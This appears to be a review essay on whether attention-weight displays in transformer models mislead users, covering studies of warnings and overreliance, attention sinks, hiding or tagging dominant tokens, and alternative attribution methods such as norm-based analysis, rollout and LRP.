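The warning was that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image can greatly change both the prediction and the heatmap, even though the mole is the same. This is more specific than a notice that the system can make mistakes, but it is about how stable heatmaps are, not what attention weights mean.

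People seem to have taken in the warning, because the group that saw it scored 3.99 out of 5 on a check of the introduction, against 3.40 for the others. But the warning didn't make them trust the predictions less. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was significantly higher in the group with the warning (0.731) than in the group with no examples (0.668).

These two groups also differed in whether they saw examples, so comparing them doesn't show that the warning raised trust. A fairer comparison is with the people who saw the same mix of examples without a warning. Their average trust was about 0.71, not significantly different from the warned group's 0.731. The warning may still have changed trust by a few points in either direction, but there is no sign of a large effect.

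Ventura and colleagues were mainly interested in calibration, meaning how closely people's trust matched the system's performance. They compared trust ratings with six measures of performance, including the system's accuracy on the cases each person saw. The group with the warning and the group without examples differed significantly in half the comparisons for trust in individual predictions. People's calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases.

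Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. On average, which of five sets of cases a person saw explained 30.6% of the variance in calibration, the distance between trust and performance, while the introduction explained another 3.2%. But part of this difference probably comes from how calibration is calculated. Most of the performance measures changed from one set of cases to the next, so calibration would have changed even if everyone had given identical trust ratings. In the trust ratings themselves, the two effects were much closer, with the set of cases explaining 6.4% of the variance and the introduction a further 5.4%.

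The experiment doesn't show whether the warning helped people understand the heatmaps better, because nobody asked them what the heatmaps meant. Their three ratings of each prediction were also strongly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so they may have been reporting one overall impression each time.

Blanchard and colleagues describe a more encouraging experiment by Cabrera and others, who gave people short descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail. In three domains, people became better at catching errors and relied on the system more appropriately. These descriptions may have worked better than the skin-image warning because they helped people choose which cases to doubt. The skin-image warning applied equally to every image, since anyone can blur or rotate any of them.

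If that is the reason, a specific caveat about attention sinks should work better than a general disclaimer, because it identifies the part of the display to doubt. However, the evidence from Cabrera's team is about spotting wrong answers, while a caveat about sinks would have to correct a belief about how the model works.

### Explaining why a model is uncertain

A designer can also build the warning into an explanation that describes what makes the model uncertain about the particular case. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. A language model with 14 billion parameters judged whether each claim was true. People saw its verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and buttons that opened the two documents it had used as evidence. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

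One group also read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which listed passages that agreed or conflicted and described how each affected the model's certainty. The second read an explanation of the verdict, and the third saw only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the percentage.

| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was correct | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Opened all the evidence |
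|---|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the verdict. Those who read about the uncertainty accepted the fewest wrong verdicts, but also the fewest correct ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong verdicts was 37 to 39 percentage points in every group, so explaining the uncertainty hardly helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

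Some people understandably found the explanations of uncertainty confusing. In one case, the model was explaining its uncertainty about the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. It cited a sentence from the evidence as a reason to be more certain that the claim was false, then quoted part of the same sentence as a reason to be less certain. A detailed caveat about attention heads could easily confuse readers in the same way.

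People did respond to the percentage, using 62.6% of the verdicts when the model's certainty was above 50% and 46.5% when it was below. Part of this gap may be because the two sets of claims were different, but a number attached to one answer is also easier to act on than a paragraph.

Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies, where checking meant following links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people did so. Putting the documents in the same window probably made a large difference, though the earlier tasks differed in other ways too.

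People who had an explanation opened fewer documents than people who had none. Reading an explanation may therefore partly replace checking the documents, even when the explanation is meant to encourage doubt.

### Why easy checks matter

Warnings may fail because checking isn't worth the trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. In a simplified version of this account, someone who would otherwise accept the answer should check it if

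$$q \cdot a \cdot b > c$$

where *q* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *a* is the chance that checking would reveal and correct the mistake, *b* is the value of being right and *c* is the effort of checking. For example, if the AI is wrong a fifth of the time and checking always corrects the mistake, a 50-cent reward makes a check worth up to 10 cents of effort. A one-cent reward makes it worth only 0.2 cents.

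A warning mostly raises the user's estimate of *q*. If the user has no way to check, *a* is zero and the warning can't make checking worthwhile, however alarming it is.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Its usual explanation was a line from the start of the maze to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake.

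The first experiment varied the size of the maze. The line reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are hard to solve unaided, but not noticeably in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The second experiment compared the line with written directions such as "left, up, right". In the medium and large mazes, people accepted more wrong suggestions with the directions than with the line. The directions were no better than no explanation, presumably because following them on the maze took so much effort.

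An exploratory experiment then made the mistakes obvious by colouring the line blue after it passed through a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw this version, and they saw about 45 wrong suggestions in total, so the true rate may not be zero. The remaining two experiments supported the rest of the account. People relied less on wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. They also gave up more pay to have an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

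The effort or the reward changed participants' behaviour without the need for a stronger warning. All participants knew that they could reject the AI's suggestions.

The account might also explain why Bo and colleagues' disclaimer had mixed results. Someone who follows the advice to verify can reread a logic question and look for a flaw in the reasoning, but can't count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar. This is a guess, because Bo and colleagues did not vary how easy the answers were to check.

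An attention row is more like the jar than the maze. In the maze, a line through a wall is visibly wrong, but a weight of 0.80 on BOS looks the same whether the token contributed a lot or almost nothing. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether their results extend to ordinary highlights, which give only incomplete information about how a model works.

A specific caveat would probably work better if the tool also let users delete a word and see the new prediction. Without that feature, most users can't follow a warning to check whether "dull" mattered.

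### Making people judge first

A "cognitive forcing function" is a step that makes people think before they accept advice, such as giving their own answer first or waiting. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise an experiment by Buçinca and others in which these steps made people rely less on wrong predictions, but also less on correct ones. People did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a designer who relied on user ratings might remove the step that worked.

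Bad advice can still mislead people who have already given their own answer. In *Adjust for Trust* by Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), laypeople each answered 30 science questions and doctors each made 30 diagnoses. Participants answered first, then saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their answer. They learned the correct answer after every problem and reported how much they trusted the AI.

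The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. A warning that simply lowers trust would help at some moments and do harm at others.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore showed people with high trust in the AI reasons why it might be wrong, and people with low trust reasons in its favour. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses at moments of high trust also reduced overreliance, but pausing did not stop people with low trust from rejecting good advice.

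Most tools couldn't easily copy this. The researchers asked people how much they trusted the AI after every problem, and couldn't predict trust accurately from behaviour alone. The groups were also small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople for each version of the task.

Asking users for a judgement first could backfire with an attention display. A user who expects "dull" to matter and then sees it shaded may take the match as proof that the model relied on it, although both the user and the display could be wrong. Schuff and colleagues found that people's ratings partly followed their own sense of which words were important.

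The sample question about deleting a word is safer because the user can check the answer by running the model again without that word. But the user would learn whether "dull" mattered from the deletion even without the attention display.

### What a warning can offer

Warnings still have advantages. A designer can add a sentence to an existing tool without changing the model or computing anything new. Warnings also leave the data unchanged, which matters to developers who want to know what a head did rather than why the model gave a particular answer. Such a developer needs to see the weight of 0.80 on BOS. Llama-2-13B's performance collapsed when its memory no longer held the first few tokens of a book, and a developer trying to diagnose that failure from a display that omits sinks would miss the main clue.

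Experts are also better able to act on a caveat. A developer can delete a token or set a value vector to zero and measure the effect, so checking is easier and more informative for them than for an ordinary user. Giving experts the raw row with a caveat is reasonable but untested, because none of the experiments compared how experts and novices respond to a warning on an attention display.

For other users, the main objection to a warning is that it discourages a false conclusion without supplying a correct one. At best, someone who heeds it will do as well as someone who never saw the display. In the experiment by Ray and colleagues, people did about equally well with and without an attention map, so a warning that made everyone ignore the map would hardly have improved their performance. A warning could help more where a display is more harmful, but users still wouldn't learn from it which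 words the model relied on.

A warning also leaves the user responsible for any remaining mistake. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, warn that poor explanations can lead to wrong decisions and an illusion of understanding. They call such harms "caveats", after *caveat emptor*, the principle that buyers must judge the quality of goods for themselves. Users who can't inspect a model have little basis for judging the quality of its explanations.

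An accurate notice in the documentation may not legally excuse a misleading display either. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The case did not involve attention displays, but the same reasoning might apply to them.

A well-written warning can partly answer the objection by replacing the false conclusion with a true one. Beside the sink-dominated row, it could read: "This head is probably drawing little from the words of the review at this position. Other heads may be drawing more." This gives the user a reason to look at other heads as well as a reason to doubt the display. It still describes only one head, and a user who wants to know why the model called the review negative would need a different measurement.

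## Does labelling or hiding the dominant tokens help?

A warning leaves users to correct the display mentally. A tool could help by tagging each attention sink, or by hiding the sinks and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1. Hiding the sinks makes words such as "dull" easier to see, but it also conceals how little some heads do. Tagging keeps that information visible but leaves "dull" as pale as before. Both methods need a rule for identifying sinks, and every such rule misclassifies some tokens.

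### How a tool can find sinks

The simplest rule is a fixed list of tokens that usually dominate, such as the first token in a language model or the classification and separator tokens in BERT. A list needs no calculation, and it often works for the first token. Su and colleagues cite a finding that this token receives the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models.

However, a list misses any sink that nobody thought to include. Fesser and colleagues counted sinks in several versions of a vision model on 1,984 images. The ordinary version averaged 0.45 sinks per image, with 0.34 on the classification token. A list containing only that token would have covered about three quarters of the sinks. In a version whose heads could scale down their own output, the same list would have covered about half (2.02 of 3.88 per image). The other sinks were on patches of the image,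 which nobody can list in advance.

A list of tokens to label or hide can also include one that carries information. In *A Primer in BERTology*, a review of more than 150 studies of BERT, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) note that researchers usually regard the classification token as a summary of the whole sentence. If a tool always treats this token as a sink, users may therefore overlook the token that matters most to the prediction.

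Another rule sets a threshold on the attention a token receives. In a text of *L* tokens, Su and colleagues count token *j* as a sink if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} \alpha_{i,j} > \tau \mu$$

where μ is the average of these sums over all tokens and τ is a large number, such as 1,000.

With τ = 1,000, this rule never finds a sink in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. Each attention row sums to 1, so the *L* rows contain a total weight of *L*. The average token therefore receives exactly 1, and no token can receive more than *L*. In the invented review, which has five tokens, even a token that received all the attention would get only five times the average.

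Models that process text from left to right pose a further problem, because a token can receive attention only from itself and later positions. In a text of 2,000 tokens, no token in the second half could pass the threshold, even a full stop that received nearly all the attention from every later position.

Fesser and colleagues define a sink by the share of attention it receives from each position, rather than by its total attention. A token is a sink for a set of positions if every position in the set gives it a weight of at least 1 − ε. When they counted sinks in their vision models, they relaxed this and required at least 90% of the positions in a head to give the same token a weight of 0.5 or more.

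The count depends heavily on such choices. Under the 90% rule, the ordinary vision model averaged 0.25 sinks with small value vectors per image. When Fesser and colleagues required every position to give the token at least 0.5 of its attention, the average fell to 0.02.

Strict rules of this kind can miss a sink that a head uses only at some positions. In one of Fesser and colleagues' artificial tasks, a model had to leave some vectors unchanged and erase others. The sink received 99.3% of the attention from positions whose vectors had to stay unchanged, but 1.2% from positions whose vectors had to be erased. If more than a tenth of the vectors had to be erased, this sink would not count under the 90% rule, although it would dominate the display at all the remaining positions.

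The same rule can also pick out an informative token. In the artificial broadcasting task, the token that the model had to copy to every position received an average of 96.7% of the second layer's attention. When Fesser and colleagues set its value vector to zero, the model's mean squared error rose from 0.05 to 3.07. This token looks like an obvious sink if judged by attention alone, but the model couldn't do the task without its content.

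A tool could instead look for massive activations, which are unusually large numbers in the vectors passed between layers. Su and colleagues report that Kang and others used them to identify sinks precisely among image patches in models that process both images and text. Massive activations occur in a few fixed coordinates and vary little between inputs, so a tool could check those coordinates once per layer without examining every head.

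A tool that detects dominant tokens by their massive activations would need to check the right layers. These activations appear in early layers and fade in the last ones, while sinks persist in nearly all layers. If the tool checked only the last layer, which many displays show, it might find nothing unusual about a token that takes most of the attention weight there.

A sink may also have no massive activation at all. Fesser and colleagues demonstrate this with a simplified head in which the sink's score is

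$$\frac{\lambda \sigma \gamma}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here λ is the strength of the feature that causes the head to do nothing at a position, σ is how much the head's parameters amplify that feature, γ is the length of the vector at the sink, and *d* is the length of the key vectors, as before. A model can give the sink a high score through a large γ or a large σ, but only a large γ appears as a massive activation.

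None of these rules measures how much a sink contributes. To estimate this, Fesser and colleagues divide the length of the sink's value vector by the average length for the other tokens in the same head. They treat a ratio of 0.2 or less as a sign of an idle sink, which adds almost nothing, and 0.5 or more as a sign of a broadcasting sink. In the invented review, the length is 0.1 for BOS and averages 1.75 for the four words, so the ratio is about 0.06 and BOS looks idle.

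Combining attention with value size is probably the most useful approach for a display, but it leaves sinks with ratios between 0.2 and 0.5 unclassified. In the ordinary vision model, these made up about a quarter of all sinks.

Su and colleagues say that detecting sinks that change with the input, both efficiently and accurately, is an open challenge. One difficulty is that detection methods that need the finished attention weights don't fit well with fast implementations of attention. This should matter less for an attention display, which needs the weights anyway.

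### Why tools hide special tokens

In *ExBERT*, Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) introduced a tool that draws attention weights as curves between tokens and can search an annotated copy of *The Wizard of Oz* for tokens that the model represents similarly. Because special tokens have no linguistic features, the developers excluded them from this search so that users could understand the meaning of every match. They also cautioned that relying on attention alone can lead to faulty interpretations.

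Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) used exBERT in *Opening the Black Box*, a study of how BERT solves problems that don't involve language. They hid the special tokens and rescaled the other attention weights, which they say the tool's developers suggested. They explained that special tokens often receive substantial attention while acting as a no-op, and that hiding them makes "subtle attention patterns" easier to see.

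One of Ballout and colleagues' tasks was nested arithmetic, such as finding the largest number in a list where one entry is the smallest number in another list. In the last three layers, most tokens attended to the correct answer. The researchers could often tell what the model would predict just by looking at its attention.

This is a good example of what hiding can achieve, since the lines to the answer might have been too faint to notice if the separator had taken most of the weight. But after rescaling, a heavy line to the answer could represent 60% of a token's attention or only 2%. Ballout and colleagues also found that training little more than layer 10 gave better results than doing the same with layer 12. This result doesn't depend on the rescaled display and suggests that layer 10 is important for these tasks, but it doesn't show that the attention to the answer had any effect.

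Rogers and colleagues object to the related research practice of excluding special tokens and studying only the attention between words. They argue that if attention to special tokens matters to the model's predictions, conclusions based only on the other weights don't seem warranted. For example, researchers may fail to find a sentence's full grammatical structure in the attention between its words because the model has stored part of it in the classification token.

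Their objection depends on whether attention to special tokens does matter. Fesser and colleagues tested something close to this by applying the same operation inside a model. They removed a sink *s* from every row and rescaled the other weights:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_{i,j} = \frac{\alpha_{i,j}}{1 - \alpha_{i,s}} \quad \text{for } j \neq s$$

In the artificial task with an idle sink, this raised the model's error from 0.019 to 0.144. Setting the sink's value vector to zero, with all weights unchanged, left the error at 0.019. In the task with a broadcasting sink, removing the sink from the second layer's rows and rescaling raised the error from 0.048 to 2.27.

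So the idle sink affected the model through the share of attention it took, and its content didn't matter. These were tiny models trained on tasks that encourage sinks, but Fesser and colleagues found the same contrast in a pretrained vision model, where removing attention to idle sinks disrupted the model much more than setting their values to zero.

The rescaled weights in a display therefore describe a head that would behave differently from the real one. If the sink is idle, it would be more accurate to blank it out and leave the other weights as they are. In the invented review, "dull" would then stay at 10% and the whole row would look pale, correctly suggesting that the head drew little on the words.

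### Two different heads with the same display

Rescaling preserves the ratios between the remaining weights but loses their total. The table shows the row from the invented review and a second row, from a head that is almost inactive:

| Token (invented example) | First head | Second head | Either head after hiding BOS and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.80 | 0.98 | hidden |
| The | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10% |
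| film | 0.05 | 0.005 | 25% |
| was | 0.03 | 0.003 | 15% |
| dull | 0.10 | 0.010 | 50% |

Hiding BOS does solve one problem. A user could easily overlook "dull" in the original display of the first head, but it becomes the darkest word once BOS is hidden.

But the two heads now look identical, although the first gives every word ten times as much weight. If the value vectors are the same in both, "dull" can move the first head's output by up to 0.30 and the second's by only 0.03. Rescaling multiplies the weights by 5 in the first head and by 50 in the second, so a difference of half a percentage point between "dull" and "film" in the second head is displayed as 25 points.

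This could mislead the people most likely to use such tools. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) interviewed five machine learning researchers before building *AttentionViz*, a tool that plots the query and key vectors from many texts or images together. Three thought comparing heads would help them prune or edit models, for example by removing one of two heads that behave alike. If they compared the two heads in the table after rescaling, they might remove the more active one. Four wanted to find anomalies, and a hidden sink could be one.

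Rescaling can also create patterns that look meaningful. For example, Clark and colleagues describe a BERT head that links objects to their verbs. Suppose that in this head, "quickly" gives 0.97 of its attention to the separator, 0.02 to a nearby verb and 0.01 to all other tokens combined. Hiding the separator and rescaling raises the verb's share to 67%, so the head appears to link adverbs to verbs, although its function probably doesn't apply to "quickly".

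If a display hides BOS and averages over heads, the result depends on whether the tool rescales the remaining weights before or after averaging. Suppose a nearly idle head gives 0.98 to BOS, 0.018 to "film" and 0.002 to "dull", while a more active head gives 0.20 to BOS, 0.08 to "film" and 0.72 to "dull". Rescaling each head before averaging would give "film" and "dull" 50% each. Averaging first would give "film" 12% and "dull" 88%. The second method is better here because the nearly idle head counts for less than the one that puts most of its weight on the words.

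### When the hidden token contributes the most

In the invented review, BOS has a projected value vector of size 0.1. If the size were 1.5, the weights, and therefore the display, would stay the same. But BOS could change the head's output by up to 0.80 × 1.5 = 1.20, compared with 0.30 for "dull" and at most 0.45 for all four words together. Hiding BOS would then remove the largest contribution from view and leave "dull" with half of the visible weight.

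A fixed list or a threshold on attention would hide BOS in both cases. Fesser and colleagues' ratio would distinguish them, since it rises from about 0.06 to 0.86, well above the cut-off for a broadcasting sink. A tool should at least check tokens' value vectors before hiding them. Even then, Mudarisov and colleagues found that in some models a sink with a short value vector can contribute the most if its weight is high enough.

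How much a user loses also depends on what information the hidden token can contain. In a left-to-right model, BOS contains no information about the review. But a separator or classification token in BERT can draw on the whole passage, so hiding it could hide information from the user that later layers use to choose between a positive and a negative verdict.

### What a tag can and can't do

A tag avoids most of these problems because it leaves the attention row intact. The tool could print "sink, 80%" next to BOS for the first head in the table and "sink, 98%" for the second, so users would see that the second head draws much less on the words. It could also give the sink a different colour or pattern so that users don't mistake its shading for importance.

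A tag marks the exact place where a mistake is likely, so users don't have to work out where the warning applies, as they would with a general one such as "Attention is not explanation". In a BERT display, the tag can move from the classification token to the separator as the user switches layers.

A tag should not claim more than its detection rule can support. A fixed list supports labelling a token as a type that often attracts attention, while a threshold supports labelling it as one that receives a large share of attention from most positions. Only a rule that includes the size of the token's value vector gives any basis for a label saying that the token adds little, and even then "adds little in this head" is safer than "ignore this token".

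Mistakes are also easier to discover when a tool tags tokens than when it hides them. The user can still see the weight of a wrongly tagged word and question the tag, but may never know that a hidden word was there. A designer who wants to offer hiding could leave it off by default and, when the user turns it on, show how much of the weight is hidden.

However, a tag may not help users notice the words they overlook, since "dull" still looks pale beside BOS. One solution would be to show the sink's share as a separate number and give the darkest remaining word full colour. The words would then be as easy to compare as in a rescaled display, and the number would show how much attention is left for them. But the colours would again be relative, so some users might read the darkest word as important even when the sink has 98% of the weight.

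Ray, Bhan, Carvallo and their colleagues did not test tags or hidden sinks. A useful test would give people one of three displays: the original, the original with a tag, or a version with the sink hidden and the other weights rescaled. Shown pairs of heads like the two in the table, they would say which head in each pair took more from the words, then name the word they thought had contributed most. Researchers could check the answers against the size of each contribution.

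People who saw the rescaled display could only guess which head had taken more, because the pictures would be identical. They might still do best at naming the word, since "dull" would be easiest to notice. If so, the best display would depend on whether users wanted to compare heads or words.

Tagging or hiding the dominant tokens does not make the remaining weights faithful. Once BOS is tagged or hidden, a user may assume that the tool has dealt with the misleading part of the display and trust the rest more than before. If "film" and "dull" each had a weight of 0.10 in the invented review, they would have the same shade and neither would have a tag, although "dull" could change the head's output by 0.30 and "film" by only 0.20.

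## Do other measures of a token's influence give a better display?

A tool can also keep the shaded words or lines but base them on a different measure. A more direct measure of influence could give "film" and "dull" different scores even when a head gives them equal attention weights. Researchers have proposed many such measures, and several do better than attention weights in tests of faithfulness. But they often give conflicting results, partly because they measure different things.

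### Counting the value vectors

The smallest change is to multiply each attention weight by the size of the vector it applies to. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote a head's output as a sum with one term for each token:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W^V + b^V) W^O$$

Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the vector that the layer receives at position *j*. The part in brackets is the value vector, and *W<sup>O</sup>* is the head's share of the layer's output matrix, so *f*(*x<sub>j</sub>*) is the projected value vector. The researchers' method, norm-based analysis, measures a token's contribution by the length, or norm, of α<sub>i,j</sub>*f*(*x<sub>j</sub>*).

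In the invented review, these lengths are 0.08 for BOS and 0.02, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.30 for the four words. They add up to 0.53, which gives the following shares:

| Token (invented example) | Share of attention | Share of total length |
|---|---|---|
| BOS | 80% | 15% |
| The | 2% | 4% |
| film | 5% | 19% |
| was | 3% | 6% |
| dull | 10% | 57% |

"Dull" is now the darkest word, and the tool didn't need a rule to identify BOS as a sink. The measure also separates the two heads that looked identical once BOS was hidden. In the nearly inactive head, where BOS received 98% of the attention, "dull" has 21% of the total length and BOS has 69%. For comparing heads, the lengths themselves would be better than shares, because they add up to 0.53 in the first head and 0.14 in the second.

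Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT with 992 of the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. Separators, full stops and commas again received large attention weights, but their contributions were generally small. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so separators that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors. This supports the idea that attention to a separator has almost no effect.

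The measure also makes common words fainter. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and vector length, while attention weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). The effect on a typical row may be modest, though, because vector lengths within a head usually stayed within about 22% of their average, a much narrower range than in the invented review.

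For a more independent check, Kobayashi and colleagues used a translation model to match German words with their English translations, and compared the matches with reference alignments. The weighted lengths gave more accurate matches than the attention weights did.

However, a vector's length doesn't show its direction. If "film" and "dull" each contributed a vector of length 0.30 and the two pointed in opposite directions, they would cancel out, yet the display would still shade both words dark. A long vector may also point in a direction unrelated to the verdict. A sink can still dominate the display, since in some models it often has the largest product of weight and size.

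In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) measure how far each token's vector points along the direction that raises the score of the predicted output. Tokens that raise the score get positive credit and those that lower it get negative credit, so a display could show them in two colours.

Norm-based analysis also covers only one head, or one layer if it combines the heads. In an upper layer, a long vector at the position of "dull" may carry information from "film".

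### Multiplying weights across layers

Attention rollout, one of two methods that Abnar and Zuidema introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tries to trace each position back to the original tokens. It averages the attention weights over the heads in each layer and arranges them in a matrix *W*, with one attention row per position. It then mixes in the identity matrix *I*, which stands for the residual connection that carries each position's own vector forward, and multiplies the results for all *n* layers:

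$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A} = A_n A_{n-1} \cdots A_1$$

Each row of the final matrix sums to 1 and is supposed to show how much of a position's content came from each input token.

The original evidence for rollout was encouraging. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should attend to "key". They replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout.

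Rollout's advantage over raw attention almost disappeared in a second test, which used a version of DistilBERT that classified film reviews. This test compared both measures with gradients, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

Rollout can also make a sink look more important. Suppose that a model reads from left to right and that every later position gives the first token a weight of 0.8 in every layer. Mixing in the identity matrix reduces this to 0.4 and leaves 0.6 for the other positions. But in the next layer, those positions already owe part of their content to the first token. If *s<sub>n</sub>* is the first token's share after *n* layers, then

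$$s_n = 0.4 + 0.6\,s_{n-1}, \qquad s_0 = 0, \qquad \text{so} \quad s_n = 1 - 0.6^n$$

Rollout gives the first token, the attention sink, a share of 0.40 after one layer, 0.64 after two and 0.87 after four, which is more than the raw weight of 0.8. After 12 layers the share is 0.998, and the display shows almost nothing except that token. This happens because rollout treats an attention weight as a share of the information that moves, so it assigns information to the sink even if the sink's value vector is zero.

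Abnar and Zuidema tested only models in which every position could attend to every other. They warned that rollout would favour the first tokens in models that read from left to right, and suggested adjusting for how many positions each token can reach. This would remove the general advantage of early tokens, but probably not the extra attention a sink receives. Sinks may therefore be one reason rollout did worse than raw attention when Jantsch and colleagues tested both on Llama.

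The second method, attention flow, treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the largest flow from each position back to each token. It did about as well as rollout in the last layer and better in some of the earlier ones, but it is much slower. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the amount of computation by about 4 for rollout and 16 for attention flow.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left attention flow out of its experiments for this reason. It also objected that the original study had not compared rollout and attention flow with any attribution method other than raw attention.

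Rollout uses only attention weights, so it gives the same picture whichever output a user asks about. If a model gives "negative" a probability of 60% and "positive" 40%, rollout can't show which words supported each output. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* proposes combining attention with gradients and relevance scores to make a separate map for each possible output.

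### What each measure asks

Gradients, relevance scores and deletion tests all measure a token's influence on a particular output. Gradients, including integrated gradients, measure how sensitive that output is to the input. Many tools multiply the plain gradient by the input, a method called input × gradient. Deletion tests such as leave-one-out remove a token.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides up the output's score. It works backwards from the output, passing each unit's relevance to the units that fed it in proportion to their contributions. If contributions of 4, 3 and −1 produced a value of 6, and that value has a relevance of 12, the three inputs receive 8, 6 and −2. The relevance in every layer therefore adds up to the output's score, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains.

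These methods can give different answers even for a function that fits on one line. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, use the product of three numbers, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, as an example:

| Measure | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Input × gradient | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |
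| Leave-one-out (setting the number to zero) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| LRP, if the program computes (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| LRP, if the program computes 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The gradient is largest for the smallest number, because a small increase in the 2 raises the product the most. Leave-one-out gives each number full credit, since the product is zero without it. Integrated gradients and LRP both divide 24 among the three numbers, but LRP's division depends on the order of multiplication, even though that order doesn't change the product.

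You et al. found the same weakness in two small image classifiers that always gave identical outputs but multiplied their matrices in a different order. The two models' LRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Their integrated gradients agreed perfectly but correlated negatively (−0.37) with leave-one-out, so a method's consistency across equivalent models doesn't guarantee that it measures the same thing as another method.

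### Relevance in an attention head

Attention is difficult for LRP because a head's output is the product of attention weights and value vectors, which both depend on the input. One version, CP-LRP, treats the weights as fixed and passes all relevance back through the value vectors. It is meant to show which tokens supplied the content, given where each head attended.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and others introduced in 2024, also asks which tokens determined where the head attended. It gives half of the relevance to the value vectors and half to the attention weights. The second half then goes back through the softmax to the queries and keys. If *z<sub>j</sub>* is the scaled score for token *j* and *R* stands for relevance, the rule for the softmax is

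$$R(z_j) = z_j \Big( R(\alpha_j) - \alpha_j \sum_m R(\alpha_m) \Big)$$

CP-LRP and AttnLRP can assign different relevance to a sink. BOS in the invented review has a tiny value vector, so CP-LRP gives it almost no relevance through this head. In AttnLRP, *R*(α) for BOS is also close to zero, but the rule then subtracts 0.8 times the total relevance. If that total and the score for BOS are both positive, BOS receives negative relevance and could appear as evidence against the verdict. The negative relevance makes some sense, because a higher score for BOS would leave less attention for "dull", but a user could easily conclude that the marker itself counted as evidence of a positive review.

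### Methods and tests that disagree

You et al. compared these methods on BERT models that judged film reviews from SST (single sentences) and IMDb (longer reviews). They first measured the correlation between each method's scores and leave-one-out scores. They then removed more and more tokens, starting with either the lowest-scoring or the highest-scoring ones, and compared the model's output between the two orders. A larger difference means a better ranking.

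| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion score | IMDb: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDb: deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

The two versions of LRP did best on both tests. For single sentences, CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP scored slightly better on deletion.

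On the longer reviews, leave-one-out had less than half the deletion score of either version of LRP, even though it works by deleting tokens. This is probably because reviews often make the same point more than once. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "a waste of time", deleting one phrase leaves the other, so both may get low scores. Correlation with leave-one-out is therefore a poor standard for long texts, and the low correlations for IMDb may reflect this.

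The ranking of methods also changes from one study to another. Rollout beat integrated gradients in all four columns of the table but lost to it on all three tasks when Jantsch and colleagues tested a Llama model. The studies used different models, tasks and ways of removing tokens, so a tool designer can't assume that the best method in one study will be the best elsewhere.

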